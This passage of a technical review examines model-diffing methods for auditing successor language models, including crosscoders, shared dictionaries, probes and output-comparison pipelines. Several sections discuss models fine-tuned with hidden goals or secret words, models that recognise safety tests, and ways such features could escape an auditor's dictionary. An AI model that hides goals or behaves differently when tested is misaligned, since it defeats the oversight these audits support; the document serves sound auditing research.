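Penalizing exclusive latents might reduce the false positives. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), which studies what reinforcement learning adds to a model, describes a search over 48 crosscoders, 36 of them DFCs. Some of these have a penalty on the strengths of the exclusive latents, which pushes the crosscoder to use shared latents where those suffice. Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC has no such penalty. A penalty might have merged some of the duplicate hacking latents, although it could also suppress a real difference that is small or rare.

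### What changes between runs

For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained three DFCs that reserved 5% of the latents for each model and differed only in the random seed. They also trained one DFC with 3% reserved and one with 1%, and compared the subjects of the exclusive latents.

| Subject of the latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5%, seed 1 | DFC, 5%, seed 2 | DFC, 5%, seed 3 | DFC runs |
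|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 5 |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 of 5 |
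| Falun Gong, COVID-19, Native Americans, conservative attacks on opponents (four latents) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 5 each |

The paper also reports that American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese latents appeared in two of three runs. That count covers only the three DFCs with 5% reserved. Anthropic's count of four out of five for American exceptionalism is also correct, but it includes the 1% and 3% versions. All five runs compared the same two models, so they measure how repeatable the training is and don't show how often the method would work on other pairs.

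The counts also depend on how loosely the labels are matched. In the 3% run, the latent that seems to count as American exceptionalism has a label about political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics and achievements. The standard crosscoder found a latent for partisan American political discussion, which the researchers put in a separate category. On a stricter reading, American exceptionalism appeared in three of the five DFC runs.

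The DFC's advantage over the standard crosscoder depends on how many latents the auditor reads. The standard crosscoder's China latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, and its American politics latent ranked 6,063rd. An auditor who read only the top 1,310, as many as the 1% DFC reserves, would have missed both. Reading about 6,550, as many as the 5% DFC reserves, would have reached both, but not the narrower latents for Taiwan or Hong Kong.

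Ten subjects appeared across the three 5% runs. Nine of them appeared in seed 1, the source of the main results, three in seed 2 and four in seed 3. Only party alignment appeared in both seeds 2 and 3. The researchers may have studied the first run more closely than the others, which would exaggerate the gap. If a subject has a two-in-three chance of appearing in a run, an auditor who trains one DFC misses it a third of the time, and one who trains three misses it about 4% of the time. If the chance is one in three, an auditor who trains three still misses it about 30% of the time. The table leaves out subjects that appeared in no run, so the true rate of missed subjects must be higher than the table indicates.

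The pattern for China may be another case of dictionaries dividing the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced that effect with artificial features that occupy several dimensions rather than one. Qwen's treatment of Chinese politics could be such a feature, with a broad latent in every run and separate latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the South China Sea in some. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the China latents from different runs span the same directions. If they do, the runs agree more than they appear to in the table, and an auditor would do better to compare groups of related latents than single ones.

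The paper reports no repeated runs for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, so the only unexpected finding comes from a single run. It is unknown how likely that finding is to reappear in another run.

### An exclusive representation or an exclusive concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no linear counterpart to Qwen's party-alignment direction, not that Llama lacks the concept. Their caution is sensible, because Llama was trained on a great deal of text about the Communist Party and can describe its positions.

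An exclusive latent only hints that two models might behave differently, which is much weaker evidence than an auditor might assume. One model can have an exclusive representation without any visible difference in behaviour, as with the hacking latents, and two models can also use a shared representation differently. The evidence that behaviour does differ comes from steering the models and asking them questions.

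Copyright refusal shows how the hint can be useful. DeepSeek's model presumably represents both copyright and refusing, since it refuses other kinds of request. GPT-OSS seems to have an additional direction that connects the two. A new model could plausibly differ by connecting familiar concepts in a new way, and an auditor who looked only for unfamiliar concepts would miss this.

Even the narrower claim is open to doubt, because it relies on the stitching map, which might have missed a linear counterpart in Llama. The researchers could look for one directly, using the method that gave them the persona vectors. They would average Llama's activations on text that takes the Party's side and on text that criticises it, subtract one average from the other, and steer Llama with the difference. If Llama began to repeat the official line, it would have a direction for party alignment, and the latent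 would be exclusive only in the sense that neither the crosscoder nor the stitching map had matched it.

### Successive generations from one developer

An auditor usually wants to compare a new model with its predecessor from the same company. No published work appears to have used a crosscoder to compare two generations that one developer pretrained separately. The comparison of Gemma 1 with Gemma 2 measured only how similar their matched latents were. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares responses from a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and finds that they differ mostly in style and formatting, but the two versions may well share a lineage.

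*Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026) compares vision-language models, which answer questions about images, built on three generations of Meta's Llama. Results on individual examples correlated at 0.91 between the Llama 1 and Llama 2 versions. The Llama 3 version's results correlated negatively with both, at about −0.27 and −0.21, and its activations were smaller and changed differently from layer to layer. The paper links the smaller activations partly to a new form of attention and better normalisation. It doesn't compare individual features, but its results suggest that a shared developer doesn't guarantee similar internals.

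Two generations from one company would probably be easier to align than Llama and Qwen, because the company may keep its tokenizer and much of its training text, and its policies on what to refuse will overlap. This should reduce the number of false differences, but the real differences would also be subtler. The researchers chose models likely to differ, and whether a model defends the Chinese government is an unusually stark contrast. A new generation is more likely to differ from the last in degree, for instance by being somewhat more flattering or more willing to guess. In the Llama and Qwen runs, the broad contrast appeared every time, while the finer ones appeared in only some runs. An audit of a successor would probably have to detect differences more like the finer ones.

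Companies sometimes add a whole new policy between generations, and copyright refusal is close to that case. The copyright refusal result is the most encouraging of the eight for an auditor of successor models, so the lack of repeated runs is more unfortunate here.

The models were also small. There was no frontier-model test as of March 2026, but that isn't a sign that the method failed at scale, since Anthropic describes the study as a project of its fellowship programme, which works with open models. The later papers on vision models and reinforcement learning reuse the partitioned dictionary for other questions. Variation between runs could well increase with model size, because larger models need larger dictionaries, which agree less between seeds.

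A direct test would not take much compute. Several developers have released two or more generations of open models, and outsiders already know some of the differences in how these behave. Researchers could train several DFCs on two generations from the same developer and count how many of the known differences each DFC recovers. The first diff would take about 100 processor-hours, and each further run about 24.

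## Carrying one labelled dictionary over to new models

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a new dictionary for each pair of models they compared, then needed about 500,000 queries to label it. An auditor could avoid most of this work by keeping the labelled dictionary from the previous audit and attaching the new model to it. If latent 8319 responds to the word "free" in the old model, for example, the auditor would train an encoder and a decoder that make latent 8319 respond to "free" in the new model, so the old label would still apply. Ognev and colleagues call this frozen-dictionary adaptation. It describes the new model using features the auditor already knows, so anything new would have to appear in what the old dictionary fails to rebuild.

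### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues published SharedSAE in September 2026. They trained it on four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) with 3.9 million aligned tokens of English educational web text. It has 32,768 latents, 128 of which are active on each token. As in a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each model also keeps its own list of latent strengths, which a crosscoder would merge into one. The models share only the numbering of the latents and, during training, the choice of which 128 are active.

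For each token, training goes through these steps:

1. Each model's encoder turns its activation into a list of strengths, one per latent.
2. Half the time, the four models vote on the latents. The procedure divides each list by its length, adds the four lists, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals.
3. The other half of the time, one model, picked at random, selects its own 128 strongest latents for all four.
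4. Each decoder rebuilds its model's activation from that model's strengths on the selected latents.
5. Each decoder also rebuilds its model's activation from every other model's strengths, after rescaling them. This is cross-reconstruction.

The loss gives equal weight to the average errors in steps 4 and 5. If $a_m$ is the list for model $m$, the vote in step 2 selects

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

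To see why the division matters, suppose there are two models and three latents, and only one latent can be active. Model A has strengths (80, 60, 0) and model B has (0, 3, 4). Adding them gives (80, 63, 4), which selects the first latent, although B doesn't use it. Dividing each model's strengths by their length first, 100 for A and 5 for B, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). These add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which selects the second latent, which both models use.

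Ognev and colleagues tested the other parts by removing them from an earlier version of the dictionary. When only Gemma was used to select latents, the dictionary explained 16% of the variance in Gemma's activations without step 3, compared with 73% with it. Without cross-reconstruction, each model's activations could be reconstructed from its own strengths almost as well as before, but one model's strengths explained 4% of the variance in another's activations, down from 60%. An auditor who checked only each model's own reconstruction would therefore miss that a dictionary was not properly shared.

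The rescaling in step 5 uses the length of the other model's list, which is unknown unless that model is running. A fixed scale for each model can replace it, but in the same tests this lowered the 60% result to 55%.

In the final version, with each model selecting latents alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by separate autoencoders for the four models. The researchers also replaced each model's activations with the reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. On a scale where 1 means no damage and 0 means no better than using the average activation, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate autoencoders 0.963.

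The standard crosscoder explained only 57.4% of the variance, largely because of its poor result on Gemma, and scored 0.882 on prediction. Ognev and colleagues give one reconstruction figure for the crosscoder, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from running a model alone. SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, provides better evidence. It explained 73.2% of the variance when all four models selected the latents together and 61.3% when each selected them alone, and Gemma accounts for most of the drop. The loss from running a model alone matters to an auditor monitoring a new model in use, because running its predecessors on the same text would be expensive.

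### Attaching a new model

Once the dictionary is finished, the researchers freeze the original models' encoders and decoders and train a new encoder and decoder for the model they want to attach. During this training, the original models' vote determines which latents are active on each token half the time, and the new model alone selects them the other half. Attaching one of the small models took 45 to 49 minutes on one processor, while the full dictionary had taken about four hours.

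For each attached model, the table shows the variance its latents explained when that model alone selected them, as a share of the variance explained by a separate autoencoder for that model.

| Attached model | Relation to the dictionary | Share of a separate autoencoder's result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the original four in turn | Held out of a dictionary trained on the other three | 97.9% on average |
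| Qwen3.5-2B | Uses linear attention in most layers, unlike any of the four | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Post-trained version of one of the four | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | From Tencent, which made none of the four | 101.0% |

The two figures above 100% may only mean that the separate autoencoders had room to improve. The Llama result is the least surprising, because the attached model inherited its weights from one that helped train the dictionary. The other results are more relevant to a successor pretrained from scratch. Letting Qwen3.5 select latents alone during training was essential, raising the variance explained when it ran alone from 35% to 78%.

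A held-out model attached to the dictionary could reconstruct its activations well but use the latents differently from the original models. To check this, Ognev and colleagues correlated each latent's strength in the held-out models with its strength in the original ones. The median correlation was 0.785, the same as among the models used to train the dictionary, compared with 0.45 for latents matched between separate dictionaries.

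They also reimplemented two simpler ways to attach a model. The first follows Atlas-Alignment, which fits a linear map from the new model's activations to those of a model already in the dictionary, then uses that model's encoder and decoder. The second, from *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026), fits only a new decoder, which rebuilds the new model's activations from latent strengths obtained by running the original models on the same text.

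| Method | Gemma-3-1B, held out | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| New decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear map to a model in the dictionary | 69.2% | 67.0% |

Fitting only a decoder needs little text, but the original models have to keep running. The latents also describe how the original models represent the text, so a latent for safety tests would stay inactive if only the new model recognised a prompt as a safety test.

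### How well the labels carry over

The main saving in work depends on whether labels written for one model remain true of another. Ognev and colleagues had a language model write labels for 100 latents and scored them with FADE, an automatic framework. One of its scores, clarity, measures whether a label is specific and unambiguous. When each latent had one label for all four models, only 10.6% of label-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9. The separate autoencoders did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing the dictionary doesn't explain the low clarity. But an auditor who inherited these labels would find about nine in ten too vague to rely on.

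The clear labels transferred. Shared labels that reached the threshold in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. In another test, the researchers labelled 90 latents separately for each model, using only that model's text. For 88 of the 90, all four labels named the same concept. Most of the 90 came from a group the researchers had selected for broad use and strong agreement between models, so the result mainly reflects the best latents.

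The labels are also less useful for safety than one might expect from their number. Many describe grammar or spelling, such as "possessive form" or "should". The researchers used pairs of texts that differed in a concept to search for latents from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier interpretability studies. Most candidates failed the researchers' checks, and the paper presents only six latents. The searches for moral wrongdoing and for distress both led to the same latent for negative feeling in general, which would not help an auditor tell a harmful plan from a sad story.

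A larger dictionary trained on chat models might contain more useful latents than SharedSAE, which covers four base models of roughly one billion weights and only English text. On Wikipedia articles, SharedSAE's median correlation between models fell from 0.785 to 0.72, a fairly small drop. Other connections between models, including the one Kotama and colleagues built, have done much worse outside their training text.

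### Reusing probes through a shared space

The Universal Activation Bus (Kim et al., August 2026) uses ordinary vectors for its shared space instead of latents. Each model's encoder turns its activation into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and training brings the vectors that different models produce for the same text closer together. Any tool that works on these vectors should then work on every attached model. Each model needs its own pair of adapters, one linear map into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small networks between the adapters.

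Kim and colleagues built the shared space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, then froze it and attached OLMo-2-7B. They trained OLMo's adapters both to place each text near the average position of the other four models' vectors for it and to rebuild OLMo's own activation. After training on 10,000 positions of unlabelled text, OLMo's vector for a passage was closest to another model's vector for the same passage 99.6% of the time, among 3,600 candidates. The figure was 88–89% with 3,000 positions, and 100,000 positions gave no improvement over 10,000.

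They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property of the text from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each of nine subjects on the original four models and applied it unchanged to OLMo. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average over the nine subjects (macro AUROC) was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original models. The probe for refusal, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, reached 0.970 on OLMo.

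This is impressive for probes that had never been trained on OLMo, but several of the nine tasks are easy. The toxicity probe only has to distinguish toxic comments from news articles, and the mathematics probe only has to distinguish school word problems from exam questions in other subjects. The sycophancy probe separates prompts in which a user asks "are you sure?" from ordinary prompts, so its score is little evidence of whether the model will give in and flatter the user. All three probes scored 1.000 on OLMo.

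The bias probe, which had to separate two versions of the same kind of question, scored 0.853 on OLMo and between 0.956 and 0.988 on the original models. Kim and colleagues don't report a probe trained on OLMo's own activations, so the lower score may be because information was lost in mapping to the shared space or because it was harder to read in OLMo from the start.

A high average can also hide almost complete failure on one subject. The researchers attached Qwen2.5-7B to the shared space because others had already built a natural-language autoencoder for it, a tool that describes activations in words. They converted OLMo's activations into Qwen's and had the tool describe them. A classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen's own activations then identified the subject of each text correctly 95.3% of the time for Qwen and 84.9% for OLMo. For OLMo, it recognised at least 86% of the texts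 in each of eight subjects but only 6% of those about sentiment. The sentiment probe in the shared space worked well on OLMo, so the failure arose later, either in the conversion to Qwen or in the description.

A sparse autoencoder trained in the shared space gave similar results. It selected much the same latents for OLMo as for the other models, although it was not trained on OLMo. But replacing OLMo's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.398, about three times the increase with an autoencoder trained on OLMo.

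All these results come from models that passed a screening test, which Kim and colleagues used to exclude five of nine candidates. They later attached ten more models, but all ten belong to the same families as the original four. An auditor can't choose a successor model for its compatibility, and if the successor failed the screening test, none of the old tools would be available.

### Shared labels and different effects

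A label describes when a latent is active, but an auditor also needs to know how the latent affects the model's output. Ognev and colleagues gave each latent an input score, for how well it detects a pattern in the text, and an output score, for how well steering with it promotes related text. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48, compared with about 0.9 for the clarity scores of the labels.

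In a more direct test, they added the same latent's direction to each model and recorded the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most. Two models typically shared only 19% of these tokens, compared with none for mismatched latents. The 19% figure somewhat understates the agreement, because the same effect can raise different tokens in different models. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

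The researchers also steered all four models with 12 labelled latents and had a language model judge whether the concept appeared in the answers. Steering at a moderate strength raised the share of answers containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence, while random latents had almost no effect. At twice that strength, the latents for geology and for text in capitals worked in all four models, while those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in only three. Latents that detected single words, such as names of months, never made a model write about those words.

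Wu and Che obtained a better result for refusal. They trained two versions of a dictionary with 65,536 latents, each on four of five chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. One version left out Mistral-7B and the other left out Qwen2.5-7B. They then fitted a decoder to connect each version to the model it had left out. To find the refusal latents, they compared text in which an assistant refused harmful requests with text in which it complied. Adding the directions of the ten strongest latents raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. The refusal latents therefore still worked in models that had not been used to train them.

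Kim and colleagues converted one model's activation for the last token of a prompt and had another model's upper layers finish the computation. The next token matched the second model's own prediction 72–88% of the time, far more often than it matched the first model's. When they passed an activation from Llama to Qwen and asked which AI it was, the answer was Qwen. The activation seems to carry information about the text, while the layers that use it determine much of the behaviour. An auditor who has shown that a latent is harmless in the old model would therefore still have to test it by steering the new one.

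### Using the unexplained variance as a diff

An auditor can use a frozen dictionary to identify only the features it already contains. If a new model had learned to recognise safety tests and none of the original models had, no latent would have that label. The new feature should instead contribute to the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so an auditor could try treating this reconstruction error as the diff.

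However, most of the variance the dictionary leaves unexplained is the ordinary error of any autoencoder of that size, not a result of differences between models. When Ognev and colleagues held out each of the four models and attached it afterwards, the dictionary left about 21.3% of the variance unexplained on average. Separate autoencoders for the same models left about 19.6%. Only 1.7 percentage points, or 8% of the unexplained variance, can therefore be due to using an old dictionary.

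According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a dictionary learns the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. If this is right, the part of the new model that the old dictionary doesn't capture would include many rare features that both models share, and an auditor could easily mistake them for new ones.

Total unexplained variance is also too coarse a measure to reveal a rare behaviour. A feature that makes up a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it is active, but is active on only one token in 100,000, accounts for about one millionth of the total variance. Retraining SharedSAE with another seed can change the explained variance by 0.003, which is 3,000 times as much. The auditor would need to know which tokens the dictionary reconstructs unusually badly and what those tokens have in common.

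Some new features might leave almost no trace because the new decoder absorbs them. Suppose a latent labelled "exam questions" always has a strength of 1 when it is active. The new model also represents "I am being tested" with a size of 2 on 90% of the same tokens. The decoder vector that minimises the squared error for this latent includes 1.8 units of the new feature's direction. The error is then 0.2 on nine tokens in ten and 1.8 on the tenth, and the average squared error along that direction falls from

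$$0.9 \times 2^2 = 3.6$$

to

$$0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 1.8^2 = 0.36$$

Nine tenths of the new feature has disappeared from the leftover, and the latent is still labelled "exam questions". Steering the new model with this latent might reveal the change, but an auditor would have no particular reason to try it.

Training a new encoder as well makes the leftover even smaller. Suppose the old dictionary has a latent for safety tests and the new model recognises tests more often. A new encoder can activate that latent on the additional cases, which lets the auditor see them. With only a new decoder, these cases end up in the leftover with many other things. So an auditor might want both versions, one for monitoring known features and the other for finding unfamiliar ones.

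Wu and Che tested the idea by fitting a decoder and then training a second dictionary on what the decoder failed to rebuild. They present this second dictionary as a record of what lies outside the original models. To see whether it could find a known difference, they fine-tuned three versions each of Mistral and Qwen, giving each version a different hidden goal. One version advertised an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, another defended the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and the third promoted the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god.

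They fitted each decoder on neutral text. They then collected answers to prompts that brought out the planted goal and to control prompts, and trained the second dictionary on the leftover from both. They ranked its latents by how much more active they were on the goal answers than on the control answers. The top latent always concerned the planted goal. For the dessert, it responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". Subtracting the directions of the top six latents stopped the models from pursuing the goal and did not make the control answers pursue it, although Wu and Che warn that this kind of suppression can make answers generic.

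This setting is closer to an audit of a successor than most tests with planted behaviour. The dictionary was trained on four models that did not include Mistral or Qwen, so the planted goal had to stand out among all the other differences between the new model and those four. On Mistral, Wu and Che compared their method with an autoencoder trained only on the modified model and a crosscoder that compared the modified model with Llama. The highest-ranked latent related to the goal ranked 12th on average for the autoencoder and 9th for the crosscoder.

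But the advantage may come from the training data. Wu and Che trained the second dictionary on the transcripts that contained the planted goal. In the dessert experiment on Mistral, 59% of its training tokens came from answers to the revealing prompts. The other two methods trained on 400 million tokens each, presumably of more general text. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same transcripts would have shown whether subtracting the old dictionary's reconstruction helped. The top six latents from the other methods also separated the revealing answers from the control answers at least as sharply. They were typically about ten times as active on the revealing answers as on the control answers, compared with 8.5 times for Wu and Che's method.

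The ranking also depended on knowing which prompts to use. An auditor who already had prompts that made a model advertise a dessert would see the problem in the answers. The method might help explain such a behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it would find one nobody suspected.

A further difficulty is that the dictionaries leave much of a new model's activations unexplained. On ordinary text, the dictionary trained without Mistral explained only 41% of the variance in Mistral's activations, and the one trained without Qwen explained only 27% in Qwen's. Elsewhere Wu and Che report that a decoder explained 88% for Mistral with a planted goal, and they don't account for the difference. Even the dictionary trained with Qwen included explained only 47% of the variance in Qwen's activations, so 53 of the 73 percentage points left unexplained when Qwen was excluded would probably have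 remained anyway. The exclusion does matter for behaviour, since replacing Qwen's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction changed Qwen's predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was excluded.

Wu and Che suggest that the attached decoder could also show what a new model has lost. If the vector for a safety-related latent is very short in the new model, the corresponding safety mechanism may be missing. They measure each latent with a support score, which reflects the length of its decoder vector. A latent for requests involving violence, suicide or explosives scored 0.16 in Qwen and between 0.41 and 0.71 in the original models. But a latent about hybrid technologies scored only 0.09 in Qwen, so a short vector in Qwen is weak evidence of a problem specific to safety.

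They also looked for differences that nobody had planted, starting with politics as the subject. They trained a second dictionary on the leftover from neutral text and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on answers about politics than on neutral ones. In Qwen, the leading group of latents concerned emergency powers, the suspension of news media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Subtracting this group's directions reduced the share of political prompts that Qwen refused from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers about social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. It did not affect mathematics, programming, recipe or weather prompts.

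Mistral's leftover also included a group of political latents, some about denying protest permits and treating surveillance as a response to terrorism. Wu and Che say that Qwen's result is relative to the four original models and might disappear if they added a model with a closer lineage. The old dictionary would already include any behaviour that all the original models had, so nothing would flag it as unusual.

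An auditor without a subject in mind would have to go through the whole second dictionary, which had 6,723 active latents for Qwen and 2,939 for Mistral, none with an inherited label. The Qwen total is higher than the 5,929 active latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken's diff assigned to Qwen3-8B alone, so keeping the old dictionary would not have shortened the list of possible differences.

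## Comparing two models by their outputs alone

An auditor can avoid matching two models' internals by comparing only what the models write. This works on any two models that answer questions, even if they share no weights, tokenizer or layers and the auditor can't access the weights. An internal diff between a model and its successor is therefore worth the extra work only if it finds something that comparing outputs misses.

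### Two ways to compare answers

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two pipelines on the same data. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The first pipeline relies on language models to find the differences:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ, for example that model A is more verbose.
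2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" look alike, and then groups similar differences into clusters.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The program attributes the hypothesis to the model named in most of the cluster's differences. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it drops the cluster.

The second pipeline adapts a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025). A third model, called the reader, processes the answers of both models. The reader is Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 latents. For each answer, the pipeline records the highest strength that each latent reaches on any token. It then calculates the share of each model's answers in which each latent is active. If each model gives 1,000 answers, and a latent for clarifying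 questions is active in 300 of the new model's and 100 of the old model's, the difference is 20 percentage points. Gemini relabels the latents with the largest differences and summarises them as hypotheses.

This method uses only the reader's activations, so the two models' activations don't need to be aligned. The models can differ in width, depth and tokenizer because the reader receives only their text. Both sets of answers also go through the same dictionary, so a poor dictionary can hide a difference but can't make one concept look like two, as a crosscoder sometimes does.

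The method finds only differences that appear in the text and that the reader's dictionary can represent. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for only 61,521 of the latents. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, which trained the autoencoder, removed many harmful features, the ones a safety auditor would most want.

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers, but an answer's meaning can depend on the prompt. For example, "Yes, you should do it" could be about helping a friend or hurting one. The newer pipeline therefore gives the reader both the prompt and the answer, but counts latents only on the answer.

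### Scoring the hypotheses

Both pipelines then use Gemini as a judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and decides whether the hypothesis fits the first better, the second better, or neither. The pipelines first discard hypotheses that the judge finds the original answers don't support. The researchers then test the rest on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency $f$ is the share of prompts where it applies to either answer, and its accuracy $a$ is the share of those where it points to the right model. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

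Jiang and colleagues had scored hypotheses by how much more often the behaviour occurred in one model than in the other. With this judge, the equivalent score is

$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, and always in the same model, scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. A behaviour that appears on every prompt, but with an accuracy of only 55%, also scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. The first would be far more useful to an auditor, so *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports frequency and accuracy separately. Three language models also rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it is. None of these measures can show how many real differences a pipeline missed.

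### Three pairs of models

For two of the three pairs, the researchers knew what the fine-tuning had taught. The third pair is two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Pair | Found by both pipelines | Clearest in the language-model pipeline | Clearest in the reader pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers, invented facts | Aggressive growth strategies, often in finance |
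| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive answers | Invented facts | Patterns at the end of an answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | More tables and headings in the preview | A more narrative style in the stable version | More mathematical notation in the preview |

The two pipelines scored about the same for accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model pipeline described behaviour more abstractly. For example, it described the Gemini preview as using tables to organise information, while the reader pipeline detected more pipe and hyphen characters. Jiang and colleagues had found that their method revealed larger differences than language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The similar scores in the later comparison suggest that the gap in quality came partly from weaker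 baselines and from the combined score.

Real updates were harder to describe than planted behaviours. Average accuracy was above 87% with both pipelines for the two fine-tuned pairs, but for the Gemini versions it was 63% with the language-model pipeline and 72% with the reader pipeline. Some hypotheses were still correct and easy to check. For instance, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

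Neither pipeline found that the Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. To find out why, the researchers had Claude pick out the prompts where this assumption could affect the answer, and only 57 of the 1,000 qualified. They then sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in less than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between the models. But when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, the fine-tuned model made the assumption. The prompts were therefore the main problem, and no analysis of the same answers could have found the behaviour. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

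### Successive generations

All three pairs share a lineage or probably do. The evidence on unrelated models comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared answers from Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than the others. One riddle mentioned only a carton but asked how many eggs had left a basket. Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch and answered several possible versions of the question.

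They also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. This is the closest published example to the comparison an auditor of a successor model needs. They looked for latents that appeared more often with each generation in the models' answers to 1,000 chat prompts, and used a language model to check the results. Each generation gave more nuanced answers that acknowledged trade-offs. From GPT-4.1 on, the models also began to offer personalised follow-ups.

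A second search looked for behaviour that depends on the prompt by finding pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that increasingly occurred together. It suggested that newer models more often treat objects as people when asked to play a role. On 185 new role-playing prompts, GPT-5 almost always did so.

These are real findings about successive generations, and Jiang and colleagues got them without access to the models' weights. None of them is a safety problem, though. The search also covered only behaviours that became more common, so it would have missed it if a newer model had stopped refusing certain requests.

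### Activation differences and chat-only agents

Several studies compare internal diffs with an agent that can only chat with the two models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the results. They translated the average difference into likely words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary" and the steered answers were about cakes, although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

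An agent based on GPT-5 received these internal results, could also send five prompts to both models, and then had to describe what the fine-tuning had taught. A grader scored its description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that it had the general idea. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent scored at least 2 for 91%, compared with 39% for an agent that had no internal results but could send 50 prompts. The agent with internal results scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

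*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) repeated part of this comparison with newer tools. The test models were three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made broadly misaligned by training on bad advice. The average difference method scored 3.55 on average, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) scored 3.18, a natural-language autoencoder scored 2.67, and an agent limited to five prompts scored 1.80.

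An agent with five prompts is a poor test of output comparison. On the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, it scored 1.93. Under the scoring rules in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, finding either the subject or the bad advice is enough for a 2, and higher scores require both, so the agent often missed even the general idea. Both pipelines with 1,000 prompts found harmful advice in what appears to be the same model, and the reader pipeline also detected the emphasis on finance. A fair test would give the same agent the hypotheses from an output pipeline.

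Blasi Núñez and colleagues also report a result that no output comparison could match. They studied models trained to keep a secret word while giving hints about it. A chat model processes a system prompt and some markers before the user's message, so its activations at those positions don't depend on that message. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations at these positions from the fine-tuned model's and had the natural-language autoencoder describe the difference. For many of the models, the description named the secret word, although the models had not written anything. The success with the secret word "book" is less convincing because the tool mentioned it for almost every model.

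These methods subtract activations, so they would be of little use for a successor pretrained from scratch. The natural-language autoencoder already fails on some descendants, and it became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from Qwen2.5 weights but then trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

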